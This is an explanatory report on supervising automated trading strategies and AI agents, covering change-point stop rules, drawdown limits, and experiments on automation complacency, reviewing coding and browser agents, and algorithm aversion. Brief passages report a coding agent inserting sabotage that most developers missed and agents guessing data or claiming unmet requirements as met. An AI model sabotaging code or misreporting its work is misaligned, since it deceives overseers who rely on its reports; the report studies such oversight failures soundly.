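average time to a false alarm = (2 / d²) × (e^h − h − 1)

average delay = (2 / d²) × (e^−h + h − 1)

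The delay is for a strategy that fails when its score is zero, which is the worst case.

| Average time to a false alarm | Average delay if Sharpe falls from 1 to −1 | Average delay if Sharpe falls from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 11 months |
| 10 years | 1.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 50 years | 1.8 years | 4.8 years |

Whether a longer delay is worth it depends on the costs. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes the problem as a trade-off between the loss from late detection and the loss from false alarms. Suppose the strategy runs for five years before it fails and then loses $1 million a year. Each false alarm leads to three months of checks, costing $0.25 million in missed profit and $0.1 million in trading costs. Accepting a longer delay to reduce false alarms from one every two years to one every ten lowers the firm's total loss from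 about $1.4 million to about $1.3 million, but reducing them to one every fifty years raises it to about $1.9 million.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of Gary Lorden's work, recounts his 1971 proof that, when false alarms are rare, CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay in detecting a change. The proof assumes that the supervisor knows how results behave before and after the change, but a trading firm has only an estimate of how good its strategy was and usually a guess at how bad it will become.

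Monitoring several strategies also produces more false alarms than monitoring one. If each of the eight had a false alarm every ten years, independently of the others, the supervisor would face one about every 15 months. To limit the whole firm to one false alarm every ten years, she would have to set each strategy's alarm to give one about every 80 years, and the average delay would grow from 1.1 to about 2.1 years. Zhang and colleagues proved that running a separate CUSUM on each stream is close to the best way to catch the first failure, even when the streams are correlated. Combining the eight records in a cleverer way would therefore do little to shorten the delay.

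### Drawdown rules and unlucky strategies

Many firms use a simpler device, the *drawdown rule*, which stops a strategy once it has fallen a set amount below its peak. An investment manager writing in Advisor Perspectives (2025) described using stop-losses on entire quantitative strategies as well as single positions. Some firms apply loss limits to people too. The hedge fund Millennium halves the capital of a portfolio manager who loses 5% of it and typically fires one who loses 7.5%, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Wealth Advisor.

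Deciding when to pause is difficult because sound strategies have deeper and longer drawdowns than most people expect. In *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017) calculated how far below its peak a strategy with normally distributed returns should be by chance after ten years, and for how long. At a Sharpe ratio of 1, the current drawdown has a 5% chance of exceeding one and a half times the yearly volatility, and a 5% chance of having lasted more than about two years. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, it has a 5% chance of having lasted seven years or more.

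These figures describe the drawdown at a single moment. A supervisor who checks every day will act on the worst drawdown of the whole period, which is deeper. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (Landolfi, 2026) simulated this worst drawdown for a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of $1 million. Over five years, it exceeded $1.37 million half the time and $2.16 million one time in ten. Such a strategy has about a one-in-twenty chance of being past a $1.5 million limit on any given day, but over five years that limit would stop a large minority of sound strategies.

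By this standard, the trend-follower's 6% drawdown is unremarkable. If its volatility is 12% a year and its Sharpe ratio is 0.5, Landolfi's figures imply a worst drawdown of about 11% in a typical year.

Using one limit for all eight strategies would also be a mistake. Strategies such as the options seller earn small, steady profits and occasionally lose a lot. In Landolfi's three-year simulations of this style, the drawdown that only one strategy in ten exceeded was about a third deeper than with normally distributed returns. Trend-following strategies fell about as far as they would with normally distributed returns but took longer to recover. Landolfi chose the settings to represent each style and did not fit them to actual funds, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their size.

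The Sharpe ratio used to set the limit is uncertain too. Using a conservative formula, Landolfi estimates that a Sharpe ratio of 1 measured over three years has a standard error of about 0.7, so the true value could plausibly be 0.3. Rej and colleagues give three possible explanations for a drawdown beyond the 5% level: bad luck, a Sharpe ratio that was overestimated from the start, or a model that understates how often deep drawdowns occur. Their test cannot distinguish between the first two, but they still recommend erring on the side of caution, which makes sense if a false alarm leads only to a closer look.

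Bailey and López de Prado, in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, criticise how firms set these limits. Their "triple penance rule" holds that an unlucky strategy takes three times as long to recover as it took to reach its worst loss. In the worked example, a sound strategy has earned t million dollars on average after t years, and only 5% have earned less than t − 1.645 × √t million. This lower bound falls to −$0.68 million after about eight months, because volatility at first outweighs average profit, and returns to zero about two years later, at 2.7 years. A firm that allows a strategy one year to recover will therefore discard some sound strategies.

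The rule assumes that each period's return is independent of the last. If losses tend to follow losses, drawdowns run deeper. Bailey and López de Prado calculate that a fund that ignores this can understate a strategy's potential loss by as much as 70%. Using a model rather than a count of dismissed managers who later succeeded elsewhere, they estimate that some hedge funds may be dismissing more than three times as many skilled managers as they intend to.

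Varma reports in *The Stop-Loss That Stops Gains* that mechanical drawdown rules rarely worked in nearly three decades of data on dozens of exchange-traded funds. Such rules are useful only to the extent that past losses predict future ones. His finding is a weaker objection to stopping an automated strategy than to selling a broad index fund, because a strategy can permanently lose its advantage when competitors copy it, and an index fund doesn't depend on such an advantage.

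### Retuning as a separate choice

If the strategy looks weak but may still be sound, the supervisor will be tempted to retune it, because that feels constructive and avoids a stop. Retuning makes sense when she can name what changed. For example, if an exchange raises its fees, a strategy that makes many small trades should trade less, and she doesn't need two years of losses to know this.

Without a known cause, retuning usually means searching recent data for settings that would have done better, and some always would have by chance. Suppose a supervisor tries 20 settings on the past year's prices, and none has any real advantage. If their results are independent, the best will show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 on average. With three years of data, the figure is still about 1.1. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, call the general problem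 backtest overfitting. Real settings overlap, so 20 of them amount to fewer independent tries, but a supervisor who makes changes after every bad month soon tries enough additional settings to offset this.

A fairer test runs the old and new versions side by side on data that was not used in the choice. Because both versions trade in the same market, much of the luck cancels out. Suppose each has a volatility of $1 million, their results have a correlation of 0.9, and the new version is truly better by $0.5 million a year. This advantage would take about three years to reach twice its standard error, compared with 32 years if the results were uncorrelated. Even this test is too slow to guide monthly adjustments, so a firm that retunes that often must rely on its reasons for each change.

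Retuning can also keep the alarm from going off. If the supervisor resets the CUSUM score with each new version and retunes every few months, the score may never reach the alarm threshold, even if the strategy has failed. She should carry the score over unless the change is so large that the old results no longer describe the strategy.

### Restarting needs its own test

A trading strategy produces no new results while it is paused, so its drawdown doesn't change. A supervisor who paused it because of the drawdown therefore can't use that measure to decide when to restart. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (2026) gives the example of a board that cut risk at the market's low point in March 2009 and had no mechanism for getting back in. American shares rose by more than 60% over the next year.

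The checks she needs before restarting the strategy depend on why she stopped it. After a malfunction, someone has to find the cause, fix it and replay the failed session with the corrected software. The firm's record of its positions must also match the exchange's, or the strategy will resume trading based on incorrect positions. If market conditions were outside the range the strategy was designed for, she can wait until they return to the tested range and stay there, or have the strategy tested under the new conditions. A strategy that paused when volatility passed 40% should perhaps restart only below 30%, because restarting it just below 40% might make it stop and start several times a day.

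After poor results, the supervisor can keep the strategy running in a simulated account and apply CUSUM in reverse to detect a recovery. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) notes that the proof of CUSUM's optimality still holds if the sound and failed cases are swapped. In the worked example, the reversed score is twice the simulated account's rise from its lowest point. If the supervisor accepts one mistaken restart in ten years, she has to wait for a rise of about $1.6 million, which takes a recovered strategy 1.1 years on average. Simulated results tend to be better than real ones because simulated orders don't move the market.

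The decision rule also changes after a stop. Suppose half of the $0.1 million cost is for closing the positions and half is for reopening them. After a stop, the firm has only the $0.05 million reopening cost left to pay, and restarting is worthwhile if p is below 47.5%. At a p of 50%, she should let a running strategy continue but leave a stopped one off. The gap between the stopping and restarting thresholds is sensible because it keeps her from paying to reverse her decision each time the estimate moves slightly.

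The supervisor can often avoid both problems by cutting the strategy to a tenth of its size. Its Sharpe ratio stays about the same, so real results keep providing evidence at the same rate with only a tenth of the money at risk. The decision rule leaves out the value of this evidence because it includes only money gained or lost in the next period. A small trial can still mislead her if the strategy failed because its large orders were moving prices.

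### Fixing the rules in advance

The false-alarm rates above apply only to someone who sticks to a chosen threshold. A supervisor who tightens the limit after a bad week, or loosens it because she likes the strategy, has a different and unknown rate. Experiments on when people override algorithms also give reason to doubt judgements made during a loss. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* argues that pressure to cut risk is strongest when expected returns are highest. A written rule also works while the supervisor is busy with another strategy.

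But a fixed rule covers only what its author foresaw. A drawdown limit stays the same even if yesterday's loss came from a single trade that a client has since cancelled, or if a competitor has just copied the strategy. Such facts should change p before more results arrive. Fixed rules can also cause harm when many firms have similar ones. In August 2007, many quantitative share funds held similar positions, and selling by some appears to have deepened the losses of others before prices recovered.

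Firms differ on how strictly to apply such rules. Millennium enforces its limits strictly, though The Wealth Advisor reports that it occasionally makes exceptions. Its rival Citadel has no strict stop-loss, according to eFinancialCareers' *Hedge fund Millennium spells out why zombie portfolio managers exist*. Both firms have prospered, but that is weak evidence about their stop rules because the firms differ in many other ways.

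A firm can also set a fixed trigger for reviewing an agent and decide whether to pause it only after the review. Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) recommends this approach to investors who monitor fund managers. A CUSUM alarm starts a review, which compares the manager with others of similar style. A dismissal counts as correct if the manager's performance did not improve over the next three years. In the paper's historical data, dismissing every manager who set off an alarm would have been correct 52.8% of the time, and adding the review raised the share of correct decisions to 59.5%. No independent party has tested the method, and about two in five decisions were still wrong with the review.

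For the eight strategies, a fixed, automatic stop is most justified for malfunctions, where minutes matter and a false alarm does little harm. In unfamiliar conditions, automatically reducing position sizes gives the supervisor time to investigate. For poor results, the firm can write down in advance what triggers a review, who decides and what would justify a restart. The evidence of poor results takes a year or more to build up, so a few more days for a review make little difference.

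## Experiments on whether supervisors notice errors

A rule for pausing an agent helps only once the supervisor suspects an error. At the hypothetical trading firm, nothing on the screen marked the news trader's airline purchase as an error, and the supervisor caught it because she happened to remember the headline. Experiments can measure how often people catch such errors because the researchers know in advance where they are.

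### Complacency in a flight simulator

*Automation complacency* means checking an automatic system too little because it seems to be working. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh presented what they called the first empirical evidence of its effect on performance in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had briefly reported an experiment of the same design in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992).

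In the 1992 report, 24 adults did three jobs at once on a simulated aircraft display. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and backed up a computer that monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 gauge faults. When the computer detected one, a red light came on and it fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the wandering pointer and press a key. The researchers asked participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also told them that the computer was not fully reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

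For some participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. In the first block, both groups caught about the same share of the faults the computer missed. In every later block, the group with the alternating computer caught a significantly larger share. After the fourth block, that group caught more than 80% of the missed faults, while detection in the constant group stayed low.

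Within the constant group, people monitored a computer that missed seven faults in every block about as poorly as one that missed two, with no significant difference between them. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the effect of constant reliability. They reasoned that people form an opinion of a device early and stop revising it if the device keeps behaving the same way. Lack of skill cannot explain the result, since both groups had detected faults well when monitoring by hand. When the researchers switched the gauge computer off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the other group.

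The 1993 paper reports two experiments with 40 people. Complacency appeared only when other work competed for their attention, as it does for a supervisor who watches eight strategies and also answers the telephone. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected the computer's misses very efficiently, regardless of how reliable it was.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied the related *out-of-the-loop problem*, in which people who have left a task to automation are poorly prepared to take over, as Bainbridge had warned. Parasuraman and colleagues had looked for this problem in another experiment in the 1992 report, where people took a task back after ten minutes of automation. They found no lasting loss of performance, although with six people per group and such short periods they could have missed one. The same participants had not been watching the automated task closely, and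 reported only between a quarter and half of the oddities that the researchers had planted in it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also covers *automation bias*, in which people follow a machine's wrong recommendation or overlook a problem the machine did not flag. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals. Firms may therefore be unable to solve the problem with a training course or a second reviewer.

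### Coding agents with hidden faults

Faults in an AI agent's work are often harder to see than a gauge fault in the simulator, which was plain to anyone who looked at the right dial. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent to write six short functions each. The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks, had a fault that made the supplied tests fail in another two, and had a *silent defect*, a fault that the supplied tests did not detect, in the remaining two.

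Participants' code had to pass the supplied tests before they handed it over, but the instructions said these tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent. The researchers tracked their eyes, heart rate, typing and cursor movements.

The study distinguishes three kinds of oversight that people usually treat as one. *Perceived oversight* is how confident people felt and how thorough they believe they were. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly did to check the work, such as running extra tests or rereading the requirements. *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the fault.

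Participants readily spotted the faults that made tests fail, but they resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to resolve a silent defect, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They had not been idle either. In 65 of the 71 cases they did at least one check beyond the supplied tests. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got:

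| How far the review got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the supplied tests | 6 |
| General checks only, such as rerunning the given example | 23 |
| Tested a real risk, but not the one that had gone wrong | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the fault, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Found and fixed the fault | 28 |

One task shows why participants' extensive checking achieved little. The function was supposed to calculate a customer's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and a reasonable test with a cancelled charge would still pass. To expose the fault, participants had to test a refund, for example by entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund, and notice that the balance was $50 instead of zero. Participants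 resolved this defect, the easiest of the six, 75% of the time, and the hardest only 8% of the time.

A check is worth doing only if its result would differ when the fault is present. Two-thirds of the missed defects got through because nobody had run a check aimed at a specific risk. Some participants asked the agent itself to check the code or write the tests, which can work if the person understands what the tests leave out. The trading supervisor has the same difficulty with the news trader. She could confirm that the airline order was within its limits, that it traded at a fair price and that the position matched the exchange's records. All three checks would pass, and she would find the mistake only by checking the date of the original story.

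### What distinguished the people who found the fault

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Part of that gap must be time spent repairing the code. They were not typing for 62% of the time on defects they caught, compared with 43% on those they missed, probably because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would find the defect. An employer that monitors supervisors by counting their clicks would therefore learn little about who notices errors, and might reward people who miss them.

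People's sense of their own thoroughness was somewhat more informative than their confidence. Sixteen participants caught one of their two silent defects and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated themselves on average almost one point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. The rating was useful only for comparing the same person's work across tasks, since people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others.

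Programming skill also helped. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect, so supervisors apparently need to know the work itself, not just how to use agents.

Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. They recognised faults more often when they checked, though they did not check more often than before. This gives some support to planting errors among a reviewer's cases and disclosing the results afterwards. However, participants also learned from the feedback that the study contained hidden faults, and one said it made them suspect a trap. The gain might be smaller at work, where most outputs are correct.

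A visible failure seemed to sharpen participants' attention only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive because those 11 cases came from only six people.

### Does a better display help?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a clearer account of an agent's work could help people who run the wrong checks choose the right ones. Its three studies each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps with screenshots.

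In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the ordinary display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and guessed it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

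The second study compared three summaries of finished work. A *flowchart* showed the agent's steps in order. A *citation* summary explained the answer in prose with links to the evidence. A *specification* listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, which suggests that showing only the steps is risky, because an agent can carry out a step badly even when the plan is sensible.

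For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification and linked each requirement to the screenshot that supported it. Each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when a participant caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
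| Confidence when a participant accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The accuracy gain amounts to two judgements out of 48. The paper's averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. The time saving is uncertain too, because its confidence interval includes zero. The clearest change was an unwelcome increase in participants' confidence when they missed errors.

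The new display's green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers prepared the annotations by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick. The study's design also favored the old display, because participants could open a browser and do the task themselves, which few people would do for an everyday errand.

### Supervising several coding agents

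Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot, a tool that helps a developer divide work among several coding agents and shows on one screen which agents are working, finished or waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers each worked on two small software projects, one with the tool and one without it, spending up to 20 minutes on each. Each project had six change requests, known as tickets.

With ParallelPilot, the developers completed 5.7 tickets on average, compared with 4.2 without it, and 63% more tickets per minute. The tool also raised fan-out, from 2.3 agents to 3.3 at the busiest moment. On a seven-point scale, the developers rated how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them at 6.2 with the tool and 3.6 without it, and the effort of keeping track at 2.8 with it and 4.6 without.

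ParallelPilot improved both output and participants' experience, but it is not known whether it improved the quality of the work. Long and colleagues checked only that the code for each completed ticket existed. They did not ask participants to review code in either condition or measure how many faults remained. Participants' ratings of whether their interventions had redirected the agent rose only from 3.9 to 4.1, and their sense of control did not rise significantly. When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the setup without it.

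Some participants thought the tool had a drawback. Without it, they had to work out again what an agent was doing each time they switched to it, which kept the details fresh in their minds. With the tool they did less of this, and one reported "not thinking as hard". This resembles the out-of-the-loop problem, except that automation had taken over tracking the work as well as doing it. A 20-minute session is too short to show whether such developers would later struggle to repair an agent's code.

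A display that shows which agents are waiting solves the queueing problem for agents that ask for help, but it does not help a supervisor notice when an agent wrongly reports success. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

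### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

The errors in the coding and question-answering studies came from the agent, but errors can also come from other people who want the agent to act against the interests of the person it acts for. *Dark patterns* are website designs that steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 16 such designs on 22 people, who did not know what the study was about. Each person completed eight tasks alone. For another eight, they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. They could pause the recording or reject the agent's actions, and letting the recording run counted as approval.

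Tang and colleagues say that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks. Their figures show that the avoidance rate was higher with supervision in ten tasks, lower in two, and equal in four, where everyone avoided the trick with or without supervision. Across all 16 tasks, the rates average 72% for people working alone and 85% for people supervising the agent.

It would be a mistake to credit the supervisors with the whole improvement. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 designs by itself, often without recognising them as manipulative. In the other five it stopped to ask the user for confirmation. These were the five designs that supervisors handled worst:

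| Design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only looked compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about step-by-step approval. When an agent asks for permission at a risky moment, the person deciding may fall for the same trick, and has seen less of the page than someone doing the task by hand.

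Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when they supervised the agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several supervisors looked only at the product the agent had picked, which the researchers call *attentional tunnelling*. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Some of their success came from caution rather than insight, because they often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. That works well for online shopping, where stopping does little harm, but less well for the options seller.

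### From gauges to agents

In both the simulator and the agent studies, people looked less closely when a display reported success. The signal was a green light in 1992 and a set of passed tests or a row of green ticks in 2026. Knowing about the risk gave people little protection. The simulator's instructions warned participants that the computer would miss faults, and the coding study's instructions said that the tests were incomplete.

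The experiments give conflicting results on workload. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly every error, but the programmers missed most of the silent defects even though they worked on one function at a time. This is probably because anyone who looks at a wandering pointer can see that it is wrong, while a missing refund shows up only if someone thinks to test refunds. Giving a trading supervisor four strategies to watch instead of eight would probably help her notice a frozen price feed or a position that is far too large. It would help much less with a strategy that trades sensibly on a false assumption, unless she also knows which assumption to check.

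None of these experiments can show how often working supervisors miss errors. The agent studies had between 12 and 36 participants, and some key comparisons depended on fewer than a dozen. Nobody lost money by missing a fault. One participant in the coding study said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high. The work was also unfamiliar, whereas a trader who has watched a strategy for years knows how it normally behaves. Real supervisors might therefore do better.

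But there are also reasons to expect supervisors to do worse in practice than in these experiments. Four of the six functions in the coding study started out faulty, as did half of the answers in the last Magentic-UI study, and people who see errors that often have good reason to stay suspicious. Participants also knew that researchers were watching them. A supervisor whose agent makes one serious mistake in six months has neither reason to stay alert, and sessions of an hour or two cannot show how six uneventful months affect her attention. A firm could test this by occasionally feeding the news trader an old headline in a simulated account and counting how many of these headlines its supervisors catch.

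## Experiments on when people override or switch off an algorithm

A supervisor who notices a problem can still make things worse by stepping in. The quantitative trader E. P. Chan wrote that it is "seldom a good idea to manually override a model", however dangerous the market looks. *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) quotes him at the start, then reports on a laboratory market where people could run trading software, switch it off and trade by hand.

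### Trading robots with an off switch

The experiment had 137 participants in 17 sessions, nearly all with eight traders. In each market, participants traded one type of share, which lasted 15 periods of a few minutes each. At the end of every period the share paid a random dividend that averaged $0.50 in experimental money, and after the last dividend it expired worthless. It was therefore worth $7.50 at the start and $0.50 less after each dividend. Participants learned this in the instructions, but markets of this design regularly produce bubbles.

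In 13 sessions, participants could also launch simple robots. A participant chose a price, and the robot either kept an order standing at that price or waited for someone else to offer that price or better. Some participants could stop and replace a robot at any time. Others could not stop it until the period ended, and in three of those sessions they also paid a penalty if they took too long to launch one. Everyone could still trade by hand, so a participant who could not stop a bad robot could trade in the opposite direction.

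Asparouhova and colleagues expected robots to shrink the bubbles, because setting a price in advance forces people to think about what the share is worth. They expected the largest effect where nobody could stop a robot.

| Sessions | Average gap between price and true value |
|---|---|
| Trading by hand only | $1.79 |
| Robots that participants could stop | $1.72 |
| Robots that ran until the period ended | $2.09 |
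| The same, with a penalty for not using one | $1.61 |

All four gaps are large for a share worth $4 on average over its life. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the off switch had no measurable effect on mispricing. However, two of the groups had only three sessions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Participants who could stop their robots often did. In an average period, the traders in a session launched 11.2 robots and halted 9.4, or 84% of the number launched. Asparouhova and colleagues report a rate of about a third because they divided the halts by the number of orders the robots placed. Many of the halts were probably routine, since the asset being traded lost value every period and a robot's fixed price soon went out of date. Others look like indecision. In the first period of one session, participants launched 35 robots but had only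 five running at any one time, and the researchers attribute the sharp price swings that followed to this rapid switching.

There is little sign that participants gave up on robots after losing money. Whether they made a profit in one period did not predict whether they used a robot in the next, but earlier robot use did. However, the profit figure combines trades made by hand and by robot, so participants may still have tended to stop robots that had just lost money. There is weak evidence that halts became somewhat more common after periods of heavy mispricing, which would be sensible because a robot with a fixed price is least suitable when prices are moving away from value.

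Robot users did not earn more on average. When the analysis included several measures of robot use together, each extra robot launched was associated with earnings 1.78 higher, and each extra percentage point of orders left to robots with earnings 1.44 lower. Asparouhova and colleagues give these amounts in cents, but the standard errors make sense only if they are experimental dollars. In that case, leaving 50 percentage points more of one's orders to robots was associated with earning $72 less, where average earnings were $248.

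The researchers conclude that robots are profitable when people use them alongside manual trading. Another explanation they mention is that people who are good at choosing robots are also good at trading by hand. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because participants chose their own mix of robot and manual trading. The extra earnings also came mostly from other participants, since only dividends could change the group's total earnings, so participants would not all get richer if they all intervened more.

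### Abandoning an algorithm after it errs

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people drop a good algorithm by asking them to forecast outcomes that had already happened, so the researchers could check that the algorithm was good. In some of the five studies, participants predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates, and in others they ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data.

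In the first study, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw their own errors and the model's. Others saw only their own errors, only the model's, or neither. Each participant then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students would determine their cash bonus. The expected bonus was $1.78 for choosing the model and $1.38 for choosing their own forecasts.

In all four studies that varied what participants saw, people who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. Seeing their own larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts. Seeing the model perform also made people less likely to choose it over another participant's forecasts, so pride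 in one's own work can't be the whole explanation.

It was reasonable for people who had expected near-perfect forecasts to lose some confidence in the model. The researchers had described it as sophisticated, and its forecasts were then off by about 23 percentiles on average. But it was a mistake to choose a human forecaster instead, because the human's forecasts were off by about 27.

In the pause rule's terms, every rejection of the model was a false alarm, because the model never stopped working. Dietvorst and colleagues show that ordinary errors lead people to abandon a sound algorithm. Their studies can't show whether the same people would have quickly abandoned one that had really failed, when distrust would have helped.

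### Letting people make small changes

If people reject algorithms partly because they cannot correct them, a little control might make them more willing to use one. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested this. Before making 20 forecasts, participants were told a model's average error and chose whether to use it. If they chose the model, some had to accept its forecasts unchanged. Others could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles or 5 ranks, or could change ten of the 20 by any amount.

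| Task | Chose the model if they could not change it | Chose it if they could adjust slightly | Chose it if they could overrule ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores (288 people) | 32% | 76% | 73% |
| Airline passengers (1,040 people) | 47% | 75% | 77% |

The amount of control people had over the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a third study, 71% chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% chose it when they could adjust them by up to 2. In the first study, people who could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles adjusted them by only 4.7 on average.

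In the airline task, far more people chose the model when they could overrule ten of its forecasts than when they could not change it. This should have made the group's forecasts more accurate, but they were no better. Participants moved the ten forecasts by 4.2 ranks on average, compared with 1.8 in the group with the small allowance. These changes don't explain the whole shortfall, because the people in the ten-forecast group who refused the model also forecast unusually badly.

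Another group saw all of the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked. In both tasks, this group was more accurate than the group with the all-or-nothing choice. Seeing the model's answer first seems to have kept people from making very large errors. In a fourth study, however, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust the forecasts only slightly did better over time than people with unlimited freedom.

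A trading firm could apply this by letting the supervisor trim the trend-follower's position by up to 10% on her own judgement. Poor judgement would then cost the firm little, and she might be less tempted to switch the strategy off after a bad week. The same limit would be disastrous if the strategy malfunctioned and sent duplicate orders, because she could cut each one by only 10%. So a firm that limits her adjustments should leave the kill function unrestricted.

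### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments seem to show the opposite of algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise it. Everyone in an experiment received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

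weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In experiments by Logg and colleagues, participants gave advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. When guessing a man's weight from a photograph, they moved an average of 45% of the way from their first guess towards the advice if it carried the algorithm label, and 30% if they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds, read advice of 163 and settled on 152 would have moved 45% of the way. The pattern was the same for predictions of song rankings (37% and 21%) and of whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% and 26%). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, on average they expected people to prefer human advice.

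Several differences between the experiments help to reconcile these findings. Logg and colleagues stress that their participants had not yet seen the algorithm make a mistake. Some participants in the 2015 studies had not seen the model make mistakes either, and they preferred it or were roughly indifferent. Aversion appeared after people saw errors.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and found that 88% of people chose an algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over their own judgment. Seventy national security professionals gave less weight to advice from any source, including an algorithm, than 301 members of the public did. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's, although this comparison is based on only three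 events.

Even people who like algorithms may use them too little. Logg and colleagues told one group that an algorithm had combined the guesses of 314 people, which should have persuaded them to drop their own guesses almost entirely, but they moved only about a third of the way toward the algorithm's estimate. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) also reports preliminary findings that about as many people preferred a human as preferred an algorithm across various settings. After learning something about the algorithm, many people switched to it and many did not.

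These experiments found the least enthusiasm for algorithms among people in the trading supervisor's position. She knows the field, compares the software with her own judgement, and has watched it lose money. She will probably be too quick to override a strategy when she can see its losses. The experiments on noticing errors suggest that she will also be too trusting when the screen looks normal. On the same morning, she could stop the trend-follower over an ordinary drawdown and let the news trader keep trading on its old headline.

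### What the supervisor knows that the algorithm doesn't

An override based only on data the algorithm already has can help only if the person weighs that data better than the algorithm does, and on average people don't. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which algorithms were about 10% more accurate than human forecasters. In their follow-up, they cite five studies from 1981 to 1999 as evidence that people who adjust an algorithm's forecasts often make them worse.

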